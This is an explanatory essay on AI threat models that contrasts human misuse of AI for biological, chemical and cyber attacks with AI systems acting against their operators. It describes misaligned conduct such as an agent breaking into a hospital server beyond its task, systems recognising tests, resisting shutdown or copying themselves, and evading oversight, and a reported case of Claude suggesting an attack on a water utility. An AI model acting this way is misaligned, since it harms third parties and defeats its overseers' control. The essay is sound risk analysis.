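# Threat models in AI policy: people misusing AI and AI systems acting on their own

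## What a threat model is and how the two kinds differ

A threat model is a description of who or what could cause harm, with what abilities, by what route and against what target. Security engineers write threat models because nobody can defend against everything. For example, a bank would install thicker glass to guard against armed robbers, but audit its books to guard against dishonest clerks.

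Anyone who writes about catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI) has a threat model too, though often an unstated one. Most of these models are of two kinds. In a human-actor threat model, a person or group, such as a terrorist, a criminal or a government, intends the harm and uses AI to help cause it. In an AI-actor threat model, an AI system takes harmful actions that no one responsible for it wanted. The difference matters when choosing safeguards. Checking customers' identities, for example, hinders a terrorist but does nothing about a system that works around its own operators.

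### Five parts, and one break-in told twice

A complete threat model names an actor, the actor's intention, the actor's abilities, a route to the harm and a target. The claim "AI could cause a pandemic" includes none of these. It leaves out who would release the pathogen, why, and what AI would let that person do that they could not do before. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for very capable future systems, uses threat modelling to fill in such details. The aim is to describe the most likely pathways to harm realistically, so that the company knows which abilities to test its models for.

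For example, a hospital might keep its appointments on a server that anyone on the internet can reach and that still has its default password.

In one version, three extortionists find the server. They have some hacking skill, and an AI assistant writes the scripts they cannot write themselves. They log in, reach the patient records, encrypt them and demand money.

In the other version, which involves no criminals, a research firm asks an AI agent to compile emergency-room waiting times for every hospital in the region by Friday. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line. This hospital has not published its figures. The agent comes across the server, tries the default password, gets in and copies the appointment tables. Its thousands of queries crash the database, and the wards lose their schedule for a day. Nobody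 at the firm asked for a break-in or would have approved one.

| Part | Extortionists | Agent with a harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Three people with an AI assistant | An AI agent running for a research firm |
| Intention | Ransom money | A complete table of waiting times |
| Ability | Some skill, plus scripts from the assistant | A command line, knowledge of server software, endless retries |
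| Route | Default password, then encryption of the records | Default password, then bulk copying and a crash |
| Target | A hospital under pressure to pay | Missing figures that the hospital happens to hold |

The routes are nearly the same, and a new password would have blocked both. The main difference is intention. An assistant could refuse the extortionists' requests, and the police can later look for the people who made them. The research firm's request was innocent, so a filter on requests would have let it through. Any safeguard has to act on what the agent does, by limiting which machines it may contact and having someone watch it. "Intention" also has a different meaning in each column. For the agent, it means only the goal that the actions serve, which leaves open whether software can want anything.

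### Risk as a product

National security analysts often break risk into three factors, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report on AI and global security, applies the same formula to AI:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let a threat take hold, and consequence covers the harm that follows. A companion formula breaks threat down further, as Intent × Capability. Because risk is the product of these factors, bringing any one of them close to zero brings risk close to zero too. The report uses polio as an example. Vaccination made populations far less vulnerable, so the risk collapsed even though the virus survives.

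Now put the hospital into the formula. The extortionists fit without trouble. For the agent, the research firm's intent to harm is zero, so the product is zero, and yet the appointments have gone. An analyst can repair this by entering the agent's own goal under "intent". But the goal is a table of waiting times, and the word then no longer means a will to do harm. (Polio already strains the definition, since a virus intends nothing.)

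A second difficulty, which the Federation of American Scientists discusses at more length, is that weaknesses in how people build and supervise an AI system may create the threat itself. Normally the threat and the vulnerability are separate, as with a terrorist group and a gap in a fence. Developers train an AI system against a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as high ratings from evaluators, and it may learn to win approval rather than to be accurate. Testers may then miss the fault, because a capable system can learn to recognise a test and behave well during it. Operators then give the system credentials, memory and tools because it is of little use without them, but the same access could let a faulty system do harm.

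In the hospital case, the agent's unrestricted network access is both a vulnerability in the research firm's operations and part of a threat to the hospital. An analyst who scores both and multiplies the scores counts the same problem twice. The Federation treats the formula as a rule of thumb in any case, because its factors were never independent. Attackers adapt by moving to another weakness when one is fixed. How much the AI-specific problem of double counting matters depends on how autonomous one expects these systems to become. On the view that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology, one of several the report describes, people remain the main source of threat and the formula works reasonably well.

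In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) objects to the term "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, which some AI risks lack. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" instead, because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

### The working vocabulary

*Misuse* occurs when a person or group uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose. For example, a scammer might have a chatbot write letters to pensioners that appear to come from their bank. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the harm must go against the developer's wishes, so by their definition a government that builds its own model for attacks is not misusing it. The broader definition is better for sorting threat models, because people intend the harm whether or not the developer approves.

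*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can be mundane, as when an assistant that learned in training that raters reward agreement praises a weak argument because the user said they liked it. This alone would not make the assistant a threat actor. An AI-actor threat model requires misalignment, or something close to it, in a system with enough ability and access to do damage.

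*Loss of control* is a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer prevent, stop or contain what it does. For example, an agent could copy itself to rented servers, and the copies could keep running after the company shuts down the original. The flattering assistant is also misaligned, but it is not a case of loss of control because its operator can switch it off immediately.

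*CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and materials. One example is the nerve gas that the cult Aum Shinrikyo released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that the attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The abbreviation names only a class of weapon, but it tends to suggest a human actor. Chin, for example, classes CBRN risk as intentional and human. When drafters list "CBRN" as a danger in a policy, they have usually chosen a human-actor threat model, whether or not they notice.

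*Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using AI, compared with other available tools. If 2 in 100 amateurs complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 5 in 100 complete it when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is three percentage points. If the chatbot group also has a success rate of 2 in 100, there is no uplift, however expert the chatbot's answers sound. Because uplift measures how much AI helps a person, it applies only to human-actor threat models.

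*Open weights* means that a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model. A student can download such a model and retrain it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing requests, and the developer cannot take that copy back.

Misuse and misalignment are different problems, and solving one may aggravate the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future general-purpose agents pose catastrophic risks if they are misaligned, and that aligned ones create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. The misuse risk presumably arises because a system that faithfully does what its user wants will also do so for an extortionist. They think that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse more dangerous, but that alignment need not, in principle, have this effect.

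### Three traditions that say "safety"

Part of the confusion in policy debates comes from the word "safety." The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three ways of thinking that share that name, each with its own tools.

Accident prevention comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Practitioners worry about brittle parts and small failures that combine, and respond with testing, spare capacity and margins for error. They can usually assume nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards.

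Security specialists assume a determined opponent who is looking for a way to make the system fail. A lock that opens for one wrong key in a million is excellent protection against keys tried at random, but it won't stop a burglar who has the wrong key that works. An average failure rate is therefore of little use to these specialists, who need to know the worst input an opponent can find. Questions about terrorists and hostile states call for this approach, though the Federation notes that thinking about accidents has shaped much of the safety literature.

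With a misaligned agent, as in an accident, nobody responsible wants the harm, but as in a security problem, the source of the danger may respond to the defences. Chin distinguishes risks from incompetence, where a model fails at something people want, from risks from competence, where it succeeds at something they do not want. A self-driving car that misreads a junction is an example of the first, and the agent in the hospital's server is an example of the second.

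Two officials can agree that a model "passed its safety tests" and mean different things. One may mean that it had a low error rate, and the other that a team of hired attackers failed to get dangerous help from it. Neither result establishes how the model behaves when it detects no sign of being observed.

### How the categories changed, 2018 to 2025

The current division of threats into misuse and misalignment took several years to settle. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues, covers only scenarios in which a person or organisation uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. It leaves unintended harm to the neighbouring field of AI safety. It also excludes competitive races that erode safety and conflicts that escalate out of control because of fast autonomous weapons, though it calls these threats real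 and urgent.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described the split between misuse and accident as the prevailing one and argued that it was too narrow. They said both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes, when a person misuses the technology or a system malfunctions. Their counterexample was the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had disabled the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third, structural perspective for cases in which changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. Their historical example is the railways before the First World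 War. On one contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

In that scheme, "accident" still covered every system that behaves in unintended ways, from a car that misreads its surroundings to a machine that capably pursues the wrong goal. Hendrycks and colleagues separated these two kinds of failure. They name four sources of catastrophe and label each by its cause: malicious use (intentional), an AI race between companies or states (structural), organisational accidents like Chernobyl (accidental), and "rogue AIs" that escape human control (internal). The internal category is new and covers trouble that starts with the system's own objectives.

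Shah and colleagues also have four areas, but chose them to group risks that call for similar defences. They sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI is. Mistakes have no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering can largely address them. Structural risks arise among many parties, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues warn that the areas overlap and do not cover every risk.

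| | People intend harm | AI pursues a wrong goal | Accident | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Malicious use | Left to AI safety | Left to AI safety | Out of scope |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use | Rogue AIs | Organisational risks | AI race |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes | Structural risks |

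The columns match only roughly. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues count model theft as an organisational risk, even though theft is intentional.

The line between misalignment and mistake is the hardest of these to draw, because Shah and colleagues define misalignment as harm that the system causes "knowingly". In their technical sense, a system knows the reason for a harmful output if that reason is present in the system or its training process, so that the system could in principle predict it, even if it cannot put the reason into words. Researchers might find the reason by reading the model's internal activations. If the reason lies wholly in surroundings that the system had no information about, the harm is a mistake. Their example is an assistant that tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral.

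By this test, the hospital agent's break-in could be either a mistake or misalignment. It was a mistake if nothing on the server marked it as private, and misalignment if the login page said "staff only" and the agent's internal processing registered that the firm would object. The hospital's logs would look identical in both cases, so an investigator would need access to the model to tell which had occurred.

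## Individuals and groups seeking biological, chemical or cyber weapons

In the first version of the hospital break-in, three people had a motive and some skill, and an AI assistant supplied the rest. The best-known human-actor threat model is a larger version of that story, in which a terrorist cell or a cult wants to kill thousands of people and AI helps it make the weapon. As an argument for keeping AI out of such hands, it has five premises:

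1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. They lack the skill or resources to do so.
3. AI supplies what they lack.
4. No other obstacle would stop them.
5. Denying them the AI would stop them.

The argument depends on all five premises. For instance, better instructions don't help a group that cannot obtain the materials, and one company's refusal doesn't stop a group that can download an equally good model elsewhere. How well the premises hold depends a good deal on the weapon.

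### Small gains along a chain of steps

A weapon takes several steps to make and use, and failure at any one of them ends the attempt. Suppose there are five steps, that they are independent, and that an amateur group has a 0.3 chance of completing each. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The group's chance of completing the whole chain is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243

or 0.24%. AI help could change this in several ways:

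| Chance at each step | Chance of completing all five | Multiple of the starting chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 at every step | 0.24% | 1 |
| 0.6 at one step, 0.3 at the others | 0.49% | 2 |
| Certain success at one step, 0.3 at the others | 0.81% | 3.3 |
| 0.6 at every step | 7.8% | 32 |

Doubling the chance of success at one of the five steps doubles the overall chance. Even a perfect assistant for that step would raise the overall chance to only 0.81%, because the other four steps would be as hard as before. Doubling the chance at every step multiplies the overall chance by 32, from about one group in 410 succeeding without help to about one in 13.

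For a group that struggles with every stage, excellent help with one stage therefore adds little danger, while moderate help with all of them adds a lot. But help with one stage can add a lot of danger if that stage is the group's only weak point. For example, a team of experts with a 95% chance of success at each of four stages and a 1% chance at the fifth has a 0.8% chance of succeeding overall. Raising the chance at the fifth stage to 30% raises the overall chance to 24%.

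In practice, the steps aren't independent, because a capable or well-funded group is more likely to pass all of them. A group that fails can also often try again. Both facts tend to raise the starting chance and reduce the multiple.

### People with the wish and people with the need

Few people want to cause mass harm, but some do. Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that non-state groups have made and used sarin, the nerve agent in the Tokyo subway attack, and have tried to use biological weapons. Having fewer such groups lowers the risk only in proportion to their number. If ten groups tried in the invented example, the expected number of successes would be 0.02 without AI and 0.8 with AI help at every step.

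It is harder to establish whether such people use AI. Some evidence comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a September 2026 report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

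The people in all five cases were working scientists, several with links to state programmes or military institutes, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. One researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude's help. Anthropic judged that help to be mostly clerical, because its filters had confined the researcher to its weakest models. The same report describes four cases of conventional weapons development, and there too the users already had the hardware and expertise and wanted help with software.

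These people needed AI less than the argument assumes, and nobody has shown that those in the biology cases wanted a weapon. The report includes no amateurs, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because Anthropic selected its most notable cases. Anthropic also regards openly stated malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user, whose requests its filters would probably block immediately. An outright request for a weapon that was refused is unlikely to have been selected as a case study.

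### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI can make up for a lack of skill in biology. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

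For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory in four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals but did not provide protocols or tell them which materials to use. Together, the five tasks modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the LLM group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance easily explains a difference that small.

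The chatbots did help with parts of the work. In the LLM group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the LLM group reached every step except the successful completion of DNA assembly, where the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. The main measure required all three core tasks, so trouble with DNA assembly could cancel gains elsewhere. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because video conveys hand technique better than text does.

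Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all the tasks in a statistical model, a step they added after seeing the data. They estimated that LLM access multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a slight hindrance, no effect, or more than a doubling.

In the invented chain, a 1.42-fold gain at each of the five steps multiplies the overall chance of success by 5.8, from 0.24% to 1.4%. The two ends of the interval give 0.05% and 30%. This calculation is crude because it applies the same effect to every step, and applying an extreme value five times exaggerates the spread. Still, a range that looks fairly narrow for one task leaves wide uncertainty about a whole weapon. The pooled model also gives a reason to expect less compounding, since its ratio for the three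 core tasks together was 1.32, whereas three independent gains of 1.42 would multiply to 2.9.

The trial's null result offers little reassurance. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. The observed rates were much lower, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, two hard parts of any real project, and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process. Those omissions limit what anyone can conclude about an amateur working alone at home.

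The models have also changed since the trial ended in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

### CB-1 and CB-2

For newer models, the public evidence is mainly developers' own assessments. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which roughly match the two kinds of group in the chain example.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain a known weapon and use it to cause potentially catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's policy, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. People in this amateur group need help with most of the steps.

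CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can do the work of rare specialists whose absence would hold up a well-resourced and otherwise expert team.

*Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, treats both models as having CB-1 capabilities and places both below CB-2. Anthropic called the second judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same two classifications in July, and in September it placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". The smaller Sonnet models reached CB-1 later. In June Anthropic still considered Sonnet 5's uplift to otherwise incapable attackers limited, but it released Sonnet 5.5 as a model with CB-1 capabilities.

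This seems to contradict the trial, in which people of roughly the CB-1 type got little measurable benefit. One explanation is that the models improved. Anthropic says that its 2025 models, including one used in the trial, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can no longer give that assurance. The other explanation is that the standards of proof differ. Hong and colleagues counted novices who completed a laboratory task. Anthropic judges from several kinds of test and leans towards caution when the result is unclear, so "treated as CB-1" is a weaker claim than "shown to help amateurs build a weapon".

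The CB-2 verdicts have a different weakness because they depend on where Anthropic sets the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party record of company policies, describes a change in wording. The threshold used to refer to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a reader could fairly think the new threshold is higher.

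Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the assessment depends on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers know of dates from May 2026, at least two model releases before the one under review.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Policy documents tend to group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together, though AI could help much more with some than with others. According to Rescorla, how much it helps depends on how far a lack of knowledge holds an attacker back and how much of the missing knowledge a model can provide.

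Knowledge is probably not the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, though it may matter more for advanced designs. Rescorla cites an experiment, from well before chatbots, in which two physicists with doctorates produced a plausible weapon design from published literature alone. Getting the nuclear material is much harder, and a chatbot cannot supply it. A group without a state behind it has almost no chance of completing that step, so help with the other steps in the chain barely raises its overall chance of success. Rescorla offers no separate example for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, but by the same reasoning the material would be the obstacle there too.

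Chemical weapons fit the argument's assumptions more closely. According to Rescorla, many of the starting materials are readily available, but the laboratory work is difficult and can be very dangerous for the people doing it. AI help with technique might therefore matter. The historical evidence is also stronger than in biology, because a non-state group has already completed the whole chain, but that happened decades before modern AI and so isn't evidence about uplift. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together, so an outsider can't tell from a CB-1 rating which of the two it was based on.

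### Cyber attack

An AI system can carry out the steps of a cyber attack itself, whereas a person has to do the physical work in a biology laboratory. AI can therefore help with every stage of a cyber attack at once.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which describes a test on a simulated company network. A model has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that people would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts. No model had completed the test before, and the next best model averaged 16 steps.

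A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed.

If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 would require a 96.3% chance at each step, and finishing 6 times in 10 would require 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the completions. (With only ten attempts each, luck may account for part of the difference.)

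The tests are easier than most real attacks because the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it and gives it access, and that its performance against well-defended ones is unknown. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also reports a valid point from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence against the claim that attacks will become easier over a few years.

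Whether unskilled people benefit from AI models is a separate question from what the models can do when experts test them. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that they do. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in half an hour. Doing so then required real expertise. Later, "script kiddies" with little understanding of computers ran attack tools that others had written. According to the essay, AI is the next step in this long separation of ability from skill, and a large one.

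Anthropic reports that in spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign platform. In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data for extortion, went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer indicates who is behind it. In November 2025 it had described an espionage campaign, which it calls GTG-1002, in which AI agents ran most of the operation. That method has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that the ability to orchestrate AI tools now separates high-risk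 users from low-risk ones more than technical skill does.

But none of these cases has a control group. The activist also built custom tools and, with Claude's help, exploited a previously undocumented flaw, so it is unclear how inexperienced they were.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) gives a different impression, based on much more evidence. It drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. It found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that AI had lowered the skill needed to start committing cybercrime. Beginners got more use from ready-made scripts than from coding assistants. The people who did benefit were mostly skilled already and used AI for routine programming. The clearest effects were in schemes that criminals had already largely automated, such as search-engine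 fraud, social-media bots and some romance scams.

Script kiddies are thus evidence both for and against the worry that AI will help unskilled attackers. If older tools already let unskilled people carry out attacks, AI adds less. Hughes and colleagues also note that, besides knowledge, newcomers to these forums want company and status, which a chatbot is poor at providing.

The two sets of findings may both be right, since they cover different people and periods. Hughes and colleagues, who published in March 2026, described early patterns of use and left out organised crime groups and states. Anthropic's cases run to August and are the most striking it found rather than a representative sample. Together, the findings suggest that AI greatly helped some determined attackers during 2026, but that the typical low-level offender had changed little by the start of that year.

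### Money as the limit

Most cyber criminals want an income, so they are poor examples of people who seek mass harm. In *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, Lyne and MacColl argue that criminals change their methods when profits fall, and seldom just because a new technology appears. Ransomware gangs, who lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, already have more potential victims than they can handle. When the gang Cl0p exploited one flaw to reach data on over a thousand victims at once, there were signs that it struggled to manage them all, a problem that using AI to find more ways in would not have solved.

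On this view, the gangs lack a good way to turn stolen data into money. They take whole databases but do not have the time, or often the English, to read them. RUSI describes one group that used a language model to search a victim's files for material to use in the ransom negotiation. This use of a model would make extortion more profitable but would not make anyone better at breaking in.

Criminals' incentives to use AI may be changing. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) say that restricted access, high costs and little reason to change tactics had kept criminals from adopting it. All three barriers are now weakening, as open-weight models approach the cyber abilities of the leading commercial models and underground markets sell models with the safeguards removed.

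The argument from profit also has a gap where mass harm is concerned. Someone who wants to cut off a city's water has no need to collect a ransom. So the objection explains why ordinary crime has changed slowly, but it offers little protection against a saboteur. There is at least one case in which AI moved an attacker in that direction. SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*, an article on a security vendor's report, describes an intruder at a water utility who had no experience of industrial control systems. Claude, unprompted, identified such a system on the network and recommended attacking it. The attack failed, so the case is evidence about the choice of target and not about the ability to hit it. (It also comes from a company that sells protection.)

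### Whether refusing them AI would stop them

Suppose all the other premises hold. Withholding AI helps only if the group cannot get equivalent help elsewhere.

Rescorla thinks sophisticated users can generally get around a refusal by the leading AI companies. Capable open-weight models are already in circulation, and a later ban would not remove them. By his figures, the best Chinese models, which are open-weight, have historically trailed the leading closed models by about six months to a year, and by less on some tasks. If that gap holds, a refusal would delay these users by months.

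Denying access worked in one of Anthropic's biology cases and failed in another. The bird flu researcher could reach only old, weak models and so got little help from them. The operator of a platform for life scientists returned within days of losing its accounts and began using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. The activist who attacked political parties spent a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so checking who had signed up would have identified only those innocent customers.

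The people who got around the restrictions had technical staff, money or hacking ability, and the weak actor in this argument is assumed to have little of any of these. This difference is the best reason to think that denying access does some good, and Hughes and colleagues report encouraging evidence that safeguards on mainstream models hold back low-level criminals. But the benefit is temporary if underground sellers are starting to offer the same workarounds as a service.

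An attacker seeking biological or chemical weapons must at some point obtain physical materials, which gives authorities a further chance to intervene. Rescorla concludes that defences against these weapons will have to operate mainly in the physical world, through controls on starting materials, checks on orders for synthesised agents and ordinary police and intelligence work, all of which would also stop attackers who had never used a chatbot.

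## AI systems that act against the wishes of the people running them

Police work and controls on laboratory materials assume that somebody wants the harm. In the second version of the hospital break-in, nobody does. The research firm's agent costs the wards their schedule for a day, which is bad but a long way from a catastrophe. To get the rest of the way, an argument needs these premises:

1. The system is able to cause serious harm.
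2. It pursues something its operators did not intend, or it malfunctions.
3. It has the access it needs, or can get it.
4. Oversight fails to catch it in time.
5. Nobody can undo the harm.

The hospital agent meets the second and third conditions. Whether it meets the fourth depends on how soon the firm noticed. It fails the first and the last, because the damage was modest and the hospital had its schedule back after a day.

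In the weapons example, AI help at every step did far more for an attacker than help at one step. Greater ability could have a similar effect here, because a more capable system can do more damage and is better at gaining unauthorized access and avoiding detection. But ability alone does not make the second premise true. Evaluators therefore distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do when pushed to perform its best, from its *propensity*, what it tends to do by default. For example, a bank teller who knows the code to the safe could rob the bank, but very few tellers do.

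### Why power is useful for almost any goal

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the best-known form of the argument. The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or political strategy. They make and carry out plans. They also base those plans on a reasonably accurate model of the world, including what they would gain from having power over people.

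Suppose an AI system supplies electricity to two towns, and a flaw in its goals leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and may do harm, but the system does not try to stop engineers from correcting it. Now suppose it also breaks into other computers to improve its calculations, or blocks the engineers when they try to take it off the grid. Carlsmith calls this second kind of behaviour power-seeking, and he thinks it creates most of the existential risk from misaligned AI.

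He expects power-seeking because power helps with almost any goal. A system that stays switched on, keeps its goals unchanged and controls more computers and money will usually make more progress on whatever it is doing. So if a system has the three properties, and some of its planning serves a goal its designers did not intend, we should expect it by default to seek power in some circumstances. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones.

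In a small demonstration, OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. Both teams learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although they got no reward for holding objects. Carlsmith admits that the environment is very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the AIs did.

His full argument has six premises, each about the period up to 2070:

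1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
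6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gives the first premise a probability of 65%. He gives the second 80% if the first is true, and the third 40% if the first two are true. Multiplying these gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.208

or about 21%. His overall estimate was about 5%, so the last three premises together must get roughly 24%. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective, and they are most useful for showing where he has doubts. Of the first three premises, he is least sure of the third.

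### From a useful system to a lost one

Carlsmith worries about a system that performs well in every test but would seek power in some situation the tests left out. He does not expect companies to release systems that openly disobey, because such systems would be useless. He compares the systems he worries about to a breed of chimpanzee that is cleverer than humans and designs vaccines in return for food. The scientists know that the chimps would take over the laboratory if they saw an advantage in it. Then a pandemic starts, and somebody asks the chimps for a vaccine. Other people want help winning an election or a war, and anyone who holds back from using the chimps loses to rivals who use them.

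A system with long-term goals might also behave well in tests because deployment would give it more influence. To do this, it would have to know that it was being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps its claims onto Carlsmith's premises, lists as a precondition that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

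Early failures ought to alert people, but Carlsmith, who calls them "warning shots", gives several reasons why they may not be enough. Developers might fix only the symptom. For example, a model penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that developers can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so visible incidents may become less common even if the problem remains. Some developers will carry on despite the warnings, for profit or to keep up with a competitor.

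The second reason makes the theory hard to test, because a rise in incidents would support it but a fall would not refute it. Carlsmith answers that good test results mean little until researchers understand what goals a system is pursuing.

### Where the argument is open to doubt

Some doubts about this threat concern the kind of agent people will build. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a future in which AI agents are common but none is insatiable, and gives several reasons this might happen. Current training methods may naturally produce agents with limited aims. Such agents may also be more useful because they are more predictable, and tools with a person in charge may outperform independent agents. Regulation may also hold back the more dangerous kind. In 2021, Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that incentives to build planning systems would turn out weak. Developers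 now run thousands of such agents, so that particular doubt is much weaker. Bales's point about limited aims still holds, because an agent with a small task to finish has some use for an extra password but hardly any for control of the world. This makes small, local grabs for access more likely than a general takeover.

Training may also work better than pessimists expect. Carlsmith finds it plausible that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking would do a lot to prevent the problem, which is one reason he puts the third premise below 50%.

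People often support the argument by pointing out that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and now control their fate. Carlsmith calls this analogy suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees had no part in designing humans, whereas developers choose how to train their systems.

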